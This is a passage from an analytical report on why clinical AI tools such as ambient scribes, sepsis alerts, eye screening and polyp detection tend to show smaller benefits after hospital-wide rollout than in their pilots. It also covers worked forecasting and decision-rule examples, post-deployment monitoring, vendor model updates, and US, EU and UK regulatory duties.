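Their figure for frequent use may also be too low. About 32% of adopters (577 of 1,809) used the scribe in at least half of their visits, and these clinicians saved 27.3 minutes of documentation, compared with 9.8 for the rest. But the 1,809 includes 452 clinicians for whom the researchers had no data on use. Among those with data, 43% were frequent users. In the Mass General Brigham pilot, 48.5% of respondents said they used the scribe in at least half of their visits, so the decline in use from pilot to wider access may have been small.

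The pilot's 21-point fall in burnout and the later finding of only 16 minutes of saved time could both be correct, because the two studies measured partly different things. The pilot had no control group and surveyed the clinicians who chose to reply. Rotenstein and colleagues measured logged time for everyone with access and did not measure burnout. Physicians at UCLA also felt less burdened when using a scribe that saved them no detectable time. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-site study, says in the hospital's announcement that the time savings are unlikely to account fully for the changes in burnout. Clinicians at four of the five sites had opted in, so these results also come mostly from volunteers.

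Comparing time in notes is fairer, because several evaluations measured it from the logs. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* reports on a three-month pilot with a comparison group. Wolfe and Welsh give figures for another single-site pilot, by Duggan and colleagues.

| Evaluation | Clinicians with the scribe | Comparison group | Reduction in time in notes |
|---|---|---|---|
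| Frost and colleagues | 23 | None | 28% |
| Duggan and colleagues | 46 | None | 20% |
| *Use of an AI Scribe* | 125 | 478 clinicians | 16% |
| Stults and colleagues | 92 | None | 15% |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 1,809 | 6,772 clinicians | 10% |

The largest study found the smallest saving, but the evaluations differ in product, specialties and definitions, so the table cannot show how much of the difference in savings comes from scale. The randomised trial at UCLA found reductions of 9.5% and 1.7% for its two products, which also suggests that the small uncontrolled pilots overestimated the savings.

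Revenue estimates shrank far more. Frost and colleagues projected an extra $2,629 per clinician per month, mostly because the 23 clinicians saw 8.5% more established patients after the launch. They had no control group, so they could not rule out seasonal variation. Rotenstein and colleagues, who also priced visits at Medicare rates, estimated $167 per clinician per month, so a hospital that budgeted for the pilot's figure could overestimate its extra revenue by a factor of about 16.

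### When everyone can use the scribe

In Stanford's emergency department, attending physicians decide for each patient whether to switch on the AI scribe. During the first eight months, they used it in 976 of 8,740 encounters (11.2%), and the top tenth of users accounted for 70.5% of those 976 encounters. Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, followed the department for 13 months and found that physicians used the scribe in 18.2% of encounters.

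When physicians used the scribe, they spent 73 fewer seconds per encounter on documentation during the shift, after adjustment for differences between patients. Heavy users saved about as much per encounter as other physicians (72 and 64 seconds, respectively). Preiksaitis and colleagues calculate that a physician who used the scribe for 20 patients would save 24 minutes a shift. If physicians use it in 18.2% of encounters, the average saving is 4.4 minutes a shift, and at 11.2% it is 2.7 minutes.

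Even the 73-second saving may not apply to the encounters in which physicians left the scribe off. Physicians tended to use the scribe for younger and less seriously ill patients, and 30% of the encounters with it were by video, compared with 10% of the others. The researchers adjusted for these differences and ran several checks for bias, but they could not adjust for a physician's hunch that a visit would be simple, because no record includes it. The log also stopped counting time after only five seconds of inactivity, so part of the saving may be reading time that it missed. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, which covers a network of 14 emergency departments, found that charts closed earlier but did not find less editing time per note.

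Vanderbilt University Medical Center began its pilot of an ambient scribe with ten clinicians and expanded it to about 90. In January 2025, it gave the scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians in a single day. Wright, Nall and colleagues (2025) report in *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* that by the end of March about half had tried it and 20.1% of visit notes included its text. They point out that offering a tool to everyone lowers the percentage who use it but raises the number. If 90 pilot users had relied on the scribe for 60% of their notes, a rollout in which 2,400 clinicians used it for 20% would still produce almost nine times as many scribed notes, assuming everyone writes the same number of notes.

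Support also became thinner, with a team of ten serving the whole rollout and most clinicians training themselves from a website. The help desk received only 34 requests during the study period, but people who never tried the scribe had no reason to call, and Vanderbilt did not survey them. When staff visited clinics and asked, some clinicians said they had no iPhone or iPad, which the software needed. Others preferred to copy forward earlier notes, found the drafts too wordy, or thought their patients too complicated for the scribe.

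At McLeod, uptake was 80% in the pilot and 81% after the rollout, but the second figure covers only the 250 clinicians who had completed onboarding. The health system had invited about 675. If all 250 were among them, about 30% of those invited had become users. More may have joined since, because McLeod was adding clinicians in phases.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Google researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were using a deep-learning system to check eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede et al., 2020) reports that conditions in the clinics affected the system's performance, the nurses' work and the patients. The system rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade, often because the room was not dark enough, and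 slow internet connections kept patients waiting. Patients whose photographs were rejected could have to travel to a specialist even if their eyes were healthy.

Despite these problems, the model was accurate on the images it could grade. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covers 7,651 patients whom the Thai national programme screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, with specialists checking every image as a safeguard. It is less certain that the programme improved care. A published comment, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, accepts that the system is robust but says the study left open important questions about how AI affects the delivery of care.

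A tool's benefits can shrink at a new hospital if clinics there cannot cope with the referrals. One eye-screening programme referred 31.5% of patients, for eye disease, poor sight or ungradable images. At that rate, a hospital would need 315 specialist appointments for every 1,000 people screened. If it had only 200, the other 115 people would wait, and even a model that worked perfectly could not help them until a specialist saw them. A pilot at a hospital with spare appointments would not reveal this problem.

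In October 2024 Google described plans for a company called Perceptra to bring the diabetic retinopathy screening model to Thailand's public hospitals. A trial registration from Rajavithi Hospital, *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand*, outlines a planned evaluation of efficiency, effectiveness and satisfaction in 13 health districts. The registration lists the study as not yet enrolling and calls the real-world evidence on efficiency and effectiveness limited.

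### Chest imaging in the NHS

In 2023 NHS England launched a £21 million programme to bring AI tools for chest X-rays and CT scans to 66 hospital trusts, but many were slow to start using them. Ramsay and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics in NHS services in England*, found that contracting took four to ten months longer than planned. By June 2025, 18 months after the target date for contracts, 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the tools in clinical practice. Staff with heavy workloads had little time for the project, IT systems were old and varied between hospitals, and some clinicians were sceptical.

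This delay reduces the programme's benefit, though it isn't evidence of how well the software reads a scan. If the tools saved ten minutes per urgent scan wherever they were live, and all trusts had equal numbers of urgent scans, the average saving across the 66 trusts in June 2025 would have been 6.5 minutes. A forecast for a hospital group should therefore include the months in which some sites have paid for the tool but cannot yet use it.

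### Polyp detection in trials and in routine practice

Computer-aided polyp detection showed a smaller pooled benefit in non-randomised studies than in randomised trials. *Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia During Colonoscopy* (Hassan et al., 2023) pooled 21 randomised trials with 18,232 patients. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 44.0% of patients with the AI and 35.9% without it, a relative increase of 24%. A review of eight non-randomised studies, most of them closer to routine practice, found rates of 44% with the AI and 38% without it. The pooled relative increase was 11%, with a confidence interval from a 3% fall to a 28% rise.

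The title of the second review, *Lack of Effectiveness of Computer Aided Detection for Colorectal Neoplasia* (2024), overstates its result. The interval includes no effect, but also the 24% from the trials. The benefit may well be smaller in routine practice, since endoscopists in a trial know that researchers are counting their adenomas and may watch the AI's marks more carefully. Non-randomised studies also compare groups of patients who may differ, so the gap between 24% and 11% does not reliably measure how much benefit is lost in routine use.

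Part of the variation probably depends on endoscopists' existing skill. In the uncontrolled Norwegian study described earlier, detection rose with an AI tool among inexperienced endoscopists but not among experienced ones. A hospital that piloted a tool mainly with trainees can't assume that its senior staff will see the same gain.

Results also depend on what the tool replaces. Wolfe and Welsh describe an emergency department where physicians spent 4.3 minutes per adult patient in the notes section when working with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes when working with a human scribe. A department that already pays for human scribes could lose time by switching, even if the same product saves time for physicians who type their own notes.

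### A Belgian assistant that kept its users

A tool can remain in regular use after its pilot. Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, built a language-model assistant into its electronic record to search and summarise a patient's documents, draft notes and answer clinical questions. In a one-month pilot, 18 of 28 volunteer senior physicians used it daily and five gave up after trying it. The hospital then offered it to physicians, nurses and students. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) reports that 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations between May and October 2025, and that 561 of them (54.6%) used it at least weekly.

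The assistant was convenient to use because it opened inside the patient's record, already had the patient's details, and linked each answer to its sources. Physicians had chosen its main uses in workshops before the hospital built it.

Use was lighter after the rollout, though. The 28 pilot volunteers averaged 17 conversations each in a month, while later users averaged between 14 and 15 over five months, although many joined partway through. The purpose also changed a little. Questions about diagnosis made up 25% of conversations in the pilot, while the broader category of clinical decision support made up 11% afterwards. The 1,028 users include only people who tried the assistant, so the figure doesn't measure uptake among all staff.

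Feedback fell most, from ratings on 5.8% of replies in the pilot (47 of 815) to fewer than 1% after the rollout, when users sent 20,225 messages and gave 190 ratings. Griot and colleagues suspect that the pilot volunteers were unusually keen and behaved differently because they knew they were in a study. A hospital that relies on users to report errors would therefore hear about a much smaller share of them just as the tool reaches more patients. Griot and colleagues did not measure time saved or patients' health, so their study shows that use of the tool lasted but not whether it brought any lasting benefit.

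### Which pilots get published

Results shrink somewhat even if the tool works equally well everywhere, because hospitals and vendors are more likely to publicise good results. Suppose an AI scribe really saves ten minutes a day, and many hospitals run small pilots, each with a standard error (the typical error from chance) of ten minutes. About one pilot in six would find a statistically significant saving. If only those pilots were published, their average estimate would be 25 minutes. A later, larger study would find about ten, and readers would think the scribe had become less effective.

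Announcements are even harder to interpret. Beth Israel Lahey Health offered an AI scribe to 1,000 clinicians before expanding it to all its physicians. Fierce Healthcare's *Beth Israel Lahey Health taps Heidi for system-wide AI scribe rollout* reports that 89% of those who adopted it were satisfied with the notes and 74% said they worked less outside working hours. These percentages leave out anyone who tried the scribe and dropped it. Academic papers can have a similar gap. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* analysed how 1,295 clinicians edited their notes, but its survey results on time and stress came from 177 who had completed the onboarding.

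The causes call for different checks, and some of them can make a pilot look worse than the rollout will be.

| Cause | Likely error in the pilot's estimate | What the pilot should record |
|---|---|---|
| Selected users | Usually too high, but too low if they had little to gain | Numbers invited, starting, still using the tool and answering surveys |
| Extra support | Too high | Hours of training and help per user |
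| Equipment and data | Too high if the pilot site is better equipped, including through lost model accuracy elsewhere | Failed images, outages and unsuitable devices |
| Spare capacity to act | Too high if the pilot site has more of it | Waiting times for patients the tool flags |
| Baseline quality | Either way | Results before launch for each user, and any human help the tool replaces |
| Selective publication | Too high in the published literature | A plan registered in advance, with every planned result reported |

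### Forecast 1: reweighting by expected use

A hospital can adjust a pilot's average effect for one known difference between the pilot and the rollout, such as how much people use the tool. It calculates the effect at each level of use, then averages these effects, weighting each by the share of people it expects at that level after the rollout. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Use of the scribe | Documentation time saved per clinic day | Share of pilot clinicians | Expected share after rollout |
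|---|---|---|---|
| Most visits | 30 minutes | 60% | 25% |
| Some visits | 10 minutes | 30% | 35% |
| Hardly any | 0 minutes | 10% | 40% |

The pilot's average saving is 0.60 × 30 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.10 × 0 = 21 minutes. The forecast for the rollout is 0.25 × 30 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.40 × 0 = 11 minutes. The average falls by almost half even though the scribe saves each type of user as much time as before. The hospital can estimate the expected share of each type from the logs of a similar hospital that has already finished its rollout.

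The method relies on new frequent users saving as much time as frequent users did in the pilot. That is doubtful because people who find a scribe helpful use it more. If new frequent users save only 20 minutes, the forecast drops to 8.5 minutes. For the same reason, the hospital could not count on reaching 21 minutes by pressing reluctant clinicians to use the scribe more often.

A hospital can also reweight results by specialty. In the five-site study, documentation time fell by 26.9 minutes in primary care, 12.5 in medical specialties and 7.0 in surgical ones. Sutter's pilot group was 58% primary care, 21% medical and 21% surgical. With that mix, the five-site results would average about 20 minutes instead of 16. But correcting separately for specialty and use could count the same difference twice, because primary care clinicians may also be the more frequent users. To correct for both,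 a hospital would need the saving for each combination of specialty and use, which a small pilot cannot estimate well.

### Forecast 2: a prediction interval for a new hospital

Reweighting leaves out differences that nobody has measured. Hospitals can vary a great deal: in three uncontrolled scribe pilots, the share of respondents with burnout fell by seven percentage points at Sutter, 13 across six health systems in a study by Olson and colleagues that Wolfe and Welsh summarise, and 21 at Mass General Brigham. (The pilots did not all define burnout in the same way.)

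The useful range for a new hospital is the prediction interval, illustrated earlier with the pooled scribe results on work exhaustion. In an invented example, five hospitals use the same scribe and find that it saves 6, 12, 16, 20 and 26 minutes of documentation time per clinic day. The average is 16 and the variance is 58. Each hospital's estimate has a standard error of three minutes, so chance accounts for a variance of about 3² = 9. The remaining variance of 49 reflects real differences between hospitals.

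The 95% confidence interval for the average effect is

16 ± 2.78 × √(58 ÷ 5), or about 6.5 to 25.5 minutes.

The 2.78 is the multiplier for an estimate from five results. The 95% prediction interval for the true effect at a sixth hospital is

16 ± 2.78 × √(49 + 58 ÷ 5), or about −5.6 to 37.6 minutes.

The confidence interval allows only for uncertainty about the average, while the prediction interval also allows for how far the new hospital may be from that average, which is the extra 49 in the formula. The scribe therefore saves time on average across hospitals like these, but it could still add time at the sixth hospital.

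Data from more hospitals would narrow the confidence interval much more than the prediction interval. With 20 hospitals and the same spread of results, the confidence interval would run from about 12 to 20 minutes, but the prediction interval would still run from 1 to 31, because adding hospitals doesn't remove the differences between them.

The calculation also assumes that the new hospital resembles the ones already studied. If all five were academic centres where staff chose whether to use the scribe, results from community hospitals that made it compulsory could fall outside the 95% prediction interval more than 5% of the time. A community hospital could improve its forecast by first reweighting each of the five results to match its own expected use. If differences in use caused much of the spread, reweighting would bring the results closer together and narrow the interval.

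## Deciding whether to expand, and checking the tool afterwards

Even with a good forecast for the rest of the hospital, managers have to decide whether the expected benefit is worth the cost. If they set the standard for expansion after seeing the pilot's results, a popular tool will nearly always meet it. Haimovich and Fazel (2026), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, advise hospitals to define success, suspension and stopping criteria before the pilot starts, but give no numbers, so each hospital has to choose its own.

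### A decision rule for a sepsis alert

The hospital described earlier has 100 sepsis cases a month and gives 60% of those patients antibiotics within an hour. The rest of this example uses invented figures.

The smallest worthwhile benefit depends on what else the money could buy. Suppose the alert costs $150,000 a year, including nurses' time. For the same sum, the hospital could employ a sepsis nurse, who would get timely antibiotics to about 60 more of its 1,200 patients a year, or 5%. The alert therefore has to raise the share of patients who get timely antibiotics by at least five percentage points.

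The hospital sets the largest harm it will tolerate at five extra antibiotic courses per 1,000 admissions among patients without an infection. The upper end of the confidence interval for this increase has to stay within that limit, as with a non-inferiority margin.

Nurses should answer at least 60% of alerts within 15 minutes. If they answer fewer, the pilot shows little about how well the alert works when nurses use it. The hospital should ask whether other wards could reach the same level. Parkview Health in Indiana gave all its providers 18 generative AI features at once in October 2025. About a third of them use AI tools heavily and another third remain largely disengaged, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI pilot era is over for health systems*.

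The hospital then writes down three rules:

- Expand if the 95% confidence interval for the benefit lies above zero, the estimate is at least five points, and the limits on harm and use are both met.
- Stop if staff used the alert and the whole interval for the benefit lies below five points.
- In every other case, revise the alert or extend the pilot once, by an amount fixed in advance.

The pilot randomises wards and runs for a year, with 600 sepsis patients in each arm. Because patients are clustered within wards, each arm provides about as much information as 400 independent patients would. The table shows three possible results.

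| | Expand | Revise | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics within an hour (60% without the alert) | 71% | 64% | 58% |
| Difference in points (95% confidence interval) | +11 (4.5 to 17.5) | +4 (−2.7 to 10.7) | −2 (−8.8 to 4.8) |
| Extra antibiotic courses per 1,000 admissions | +1 (−2 to 4) | +1 (−2 to 4) | +2 (−1 to 5) |
| Alerts answered within 15 minutes | 78% | 41% | 82% |

The alert meets every condition in the "expand" column. The true gain could still be slightly under five points, since the interval starts at 4.5. The hospital could require the whole interval to be above five, but with a pilot of this size, it would then approve an alert with a true gain of ten points only about 31% of the time.

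In the "revise" column, nurses answered fewer than half of the alerts in time. If the alert appears on a screen they rarely open, the hospital can send it to their phones and run another pilot. It should not combine the results of the two pilots, because the revised alert is a different intervention.

In the "stop" column, nurses used the alert, but even the upper end of the interval is below five points, so the sepsis nurse is the better use of the money.

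An intolerable harm rules out expansion, even if the benefit is large. If the alert gained 11 points but led to nine extra antibiotic courses per 1,000 admissions (interval 6 to 12), the hospital should not expand it as it stands, but could raise the alert's threshold and run another pilot.

### When the interval includes both a useful benefit and none

If the gain is again four points, with an interval from −2.7 to 10.7, but nurses answered 80% of the alerts, there is no obvious fault to fix. The Penda trial ended in a similar position.

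Hospitals should expect some results to fall between the two rules. Leaving aside the limits on harm and use, a useless alert would meet the stopping rule in only about 31% of pilots of this size and fall between the two rules in 66%. An alert that gains exactly five points would also fall between them in 66% of pilots.

A second year of data would narrow the interval from about 6.7 points either side to 4.7. But if the hospital tests for a benefit at the 5% level after each year, a useless alert has about an 8% chance of passing at least once. Testing at the 2.9% level each time brings that chance back to 5%. Extending the pilot month by month until the result turns significant would make a useless alert much more likely to pass.

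If the result is still unclear after the extension, the default should be not to expand. An alert takes up nurses' time whether or not it has any benefit. A hospital could reasonably be more lenient with an AI scribe that clinicians can switch off, and let those who want it keep using it while the hospital checks for errors.

Haimovich and Fazel suggest suspending a tool during the pilot after a serious error attributable to it, when its error rate passes a set threshold, or when the vendor installs an update that nobody has validated. Staff then need a fallback they can use the same day. The review found no evaluation of whether such measures reduce harm, but they are easy to write down.

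### Expanding in stages

A hospital that decides to expand can still learn from the expansion if it adds wards in stages. Suppose it has 24 wards and piloted the alert on four, with four more for comparison. It could randomly choose six of the 20 wards without the alert for the next stage, compare them with the 14 still waiting, and repeat this for later stages.

The hospital should analyse the six new wards separately from the four pilot wards, because combining them would hide whether the alert works among staff who did not volunteer. The new wards should also get only the training and support that the hospital can afford to give every ward. If the benefit or the level of use falls below its limit, the hospital pauses before the next stage. With so few wards, one stage will seldom be enough to establish whether the alert helps, so the hospital should also combine the results of successive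 stages.

Whether it is right to make wards wait depends on how much doubt remains about the tool's benefit. If the pilot's result was unclear, waiting patients may be missing nothing, and they still receive usual care. Waiting is harder to defend once the benefit is clear. If the alert brings timely antibiotics to 11 more patients in every 100, and timely treatment lowers a patient's risk of death by five percentage points, waiting leads to about one extra death for every 180 patients with sepsis. That is hard to justify merely to make an estimate more precise. But if the hospital has only enough trainers for six wards at a time, most wards must wait anyway, and drawing lots is at least as fair as starting with the ward whose manager pushes hardest.

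Objections to delaying a popular AI scribe come mainly from staff, since clinicians who expect relief from paperwork may resent the wait. A short delay with a fixed end date is easier to defend than an open-ended one.

When the tool is a language model, staff in the comparison group may already be using similar tools on their own. *Hospitalists Are Already Using AI*, by Maw, Pandita and Burden, cites a 2026 survey in which two-thirds of hospital physicians used AI platforms in their clinical work, largely without any integration by their health system. The hospital should ask the comparison group what they use, and describe its result as the effect of adding the official tool to whatever they already use.

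Randomising the order may also bring the project under research rules. In the UK, the Health Research Authority (HRA, 2026) has called for greater clarity about when AI-related activities count as research. A hospital should get a ruling from its research office before the first stage, since it cannot ask for approval afterwards.

### Why a working alert looks inaccurate

Once an alert is live on every ward, checking how often its predictions come true will understate its accuracy if the alert works. When staff respond to a warning and prevent the patient from deteriorating, the records show a false alarm.

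Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients in a month and the model flags 100 of them. If staff did not respond to the flags, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would deteriorate. The table compares that baseline with two situations after go-live. In the first, staff prevent half of the deteriorations among flagged patients. In the second, the model has become less accurate and the alert prevents no deteriorations.

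| | No response to alerts | Alert prevents half | Model has become less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 | 30 of 900 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 40% |

The positive predictive value halves in both situations. A manager who watched only that figure might switch off an alert that prevents 20 deteriorations a month. Retraining the model on these records can do similar damage, because the model will then estimate such patients' risk at 20%. Some of them will fall below the alert threshold, and staff will no longer receive the warnings that kept those patients safe.

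The bias can also run the other way, as with sepsis alerts that prompt the very orders by which patients count as cases.

One simple check is to count the deteriorations among patients the model did not flag. In the example, this count stays at ten when the alert works and rises to 30 when the model gets worse. A change in case mix can also affect the count, so a change in it is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the model has got worse. Three other remedies are more direct, but each has drawbacks.

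**Held-out patients.** The software hides a random 10% of alerts and records them. Over a year that gives 120 flagged patients whose clinicians saw no alert. If 40% of them deteriorate, the 95% confidence interval is about 31% to 49%, which is enough to show that the model still picks out the right patients. But if the alert halves their risk, hiding it leads to 24 avoidable deteriorations a year. Hiding alerts would be very hard to defend for a sepsis tool with a proven benefit. It is easier to defend for a tool that schedules follow-up calls, or for patients whose scores barely reach the threshold, where the benefit is least certain. Results from these borderline patients do not apply to those with high scores.

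In a silent period, the hospital switches off the display for everyone for two weeks while the model continues to run. This is simpler to organise, but about 46 flagged patients would go without a warning, which would lead to roughly nine avoidable deteriorations, and any deskilling would add to the harm. The interval would also be wide, at around 14 points either side. An unplanned outage gives the same kind of data at no extra risk if the model keeps scoring patients, but outages are short and seldom happen at representative times.

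**Process measures.** The hospital can instead monitor the steps between the alert and the patient. This doesn't withhold warnings from anyone, but it cannot show that patients still benefit. Abdelqader and colleagues list alert burden, overrides, time to action, further tests and treatment changes, along with patient outcomes and equity. The hospital can also track the share of patients flagged each week and the share of missing inputs, which often reveal a broken data feed within days. Reviewers can judge whether a sample of alerts was justified, based on what staff knew at the time. Reviewing fifty charts a month at 15 minutes each would take 12.5 hours.

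For a high-stakes alert, hospitals should routinely track process measures and count the patients who deteriorate without being flagged. They should withhold the alert for comparison only in patients whose scores are near the threshold. Maw and colleagues point out that much of the data is already in the electronic record, but that hospitals also need to survey staff periodically and assess costs.

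### When the vendor changes the model

To monitor an AI tool, a hospital needs to know which model the tool is using. Vendors replace models, sometimes with little notice, and a pilot's results come from the version it tested. The more directly a result depended on that version, the less evidence it provides about a replacement.

| Pilot result | Does it still stand? | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
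| Accuracy, calibration and threshold | No | Run the new version silently on local patients, including subgroups |
| Alerts per shift | No | Count them during the same silent run |
| How staff respond to an alert | Mostly, if its appearance, timing and share of correct alerts are similar | Compare response rates in the first month |
| Benefit of the treatment protocol | Yes | Nothing, unless the protocol also changes |
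| Effect on patients | Only as a guide | Check the main process measure, and run a new comparison if the model flags very different patients |
| Errors in a scribe's notes | No | Review a sample of drafts from both versions |

The hospital can run both versions side by side and compare which patients each one flags. If each flags 100 patients and 80 are the same people, the old clinical evidence is a fair guide for those 80. Reviewers can then focus on the 20 patients only the new version flags and the 20 it no longer flags.

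This comparison favors the new version, because staff respond to the old version's alerts while the new one runs silently. Suppose the two are equally accurate. Of the 80 patients flagged by both, 32 would deteriorate without a response, as would eight of the 20 others flagged by each version. If staff prevent half of the deteriorations among patients flagged by the old version, 20 of its 100 patients deteriorate. Among the new version's 100 patients, 24 deteriorate: 16 of the shared patients and all eight of the others. The new version looks better only because nobody acted on its alerts for the 20 patients it alone flagged. Reviewers can avoid most of this bias by judging each alert from the information available at the time.

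Checking the tool as it changes depends on the contract, which should require notice of changes, a version number on every stored output, and a period in which the hospital can keep the old version. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025) calls for hospitals and vendors to set up clear communication channels, so that the people monitoring a tool hear of updates that may need an unplanned check. For a language model, it also helps to rerun a few hundred past cases with agreed answers after each update. This will catch obvious failures, but not a change in how clinicians use the output.

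### Reporting guidelines

Hospitals that publish their results can help other hospitals judge whether the evidence applies to them. Researchers who follow DECIDE-AI, the reporting guideline for small, early studies in live care, such as a first pilot on two wards, describe the users and their training, how closely users followed the tool's advice, how the workflow changed, any changes to the tool during the study, and errors and harms.

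For randomised trials, SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol and CONSORT-AI the final report. Both include items on the version of the algorithm, how the team obtained the input data and handled poor or missing data, what skills users needed, and how the output contributed to decisions. CONSORT-AI also includes an analysis of the tool's errors. These extensions date from 2020, but the general SPIRIT and CONSORT standards they supplement were updated in 2025, so a team planning a trial now should use the 2025 checklist with the AI items.

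The checklists are useful even to a hospital that never publishes, because its managers will need the same details when the vendor changes the model. But following one does not strengthen a weak design, so an uncontrolled pilot can meet every item in DECIDE-AI and still provide no reliable evidence about the tool's effect on mortality.

### What rules require of hospitals

Most regulation of medical AI applies to manufacturers. The rules for hospitals mainly concern controlling risk, and none of those described here requires a hospital to show that a tool improves patients' health.

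In the United States, the clearest legal duty comes from anti-discrimination law. Section 92.210 of the federal health regulations (eCFR) forbids hospitals covered by the rule to discriminate through "patient care decision support tools". These hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. A sepsis model that uses age therefore needs a check by age group. The definition excludes tools for scheduling, staffing and automated coding, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*. Hospitals had to comply by May 2025, but the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* describes the government's enforcement plans as unclear.

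The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, wrote its AI guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). They advise hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether they will validate it on a representative local sample, to monitor tools more often the closer they are to clinical decisions, and to report safety events confidentially. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) states that accreditation did not require this as of April 2026. The certification that followed in June is voluntary and does not validate individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*.

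Small hospitals may struggle to follow even voluntary guidance. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and *New guidance on responsible use of AI* warns that these hospitals may lack the expertise for an independent bias audit and have to trust the vendor. They could soon have less information about AI tools, because a federal proposal in ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* would drop the requirement for AI "model cards", which describe how a model works, from the certification of health software.

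The European Union's AI Act places more specific duties on hospitals, as "deployers" of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must follow the instructions for use, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, and monitor how it operates. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health or safety, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also tell staff before using it at work and keep its logs for at least six months. A hospital that wants to compare pilot results with those from a year later needs to keep the logs longer.

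These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A separate revision of the device rules could bring further changes for the second group, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). Many scribes may fall outside both groups, depending on their intended purpose.

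Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), hospitals using any AI tool must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The amendment also allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but does not require them to look for bias.

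In England, the DCB0160 standard, which long predates the current AI tools, requires health organisations to manage the clinical risks of any new or modified IT system. The NHS's *Guidance on Clinical Safety requirements* describes compliance as mandatory. The adopting hospital must do its own clinical risk assessment and check that the developer meets the companion standard, DCB0129. The NHS tells hospitals not to adopt products that don't meet the standards. Because DCB0160 covers modified systems, hospitals should review the risk assessment when there is a new model version.

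Both English standards are under review, and a consultation on them closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. The day before, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026). Its proposals do not bind hospitals, and the commission said the government would respond separately.
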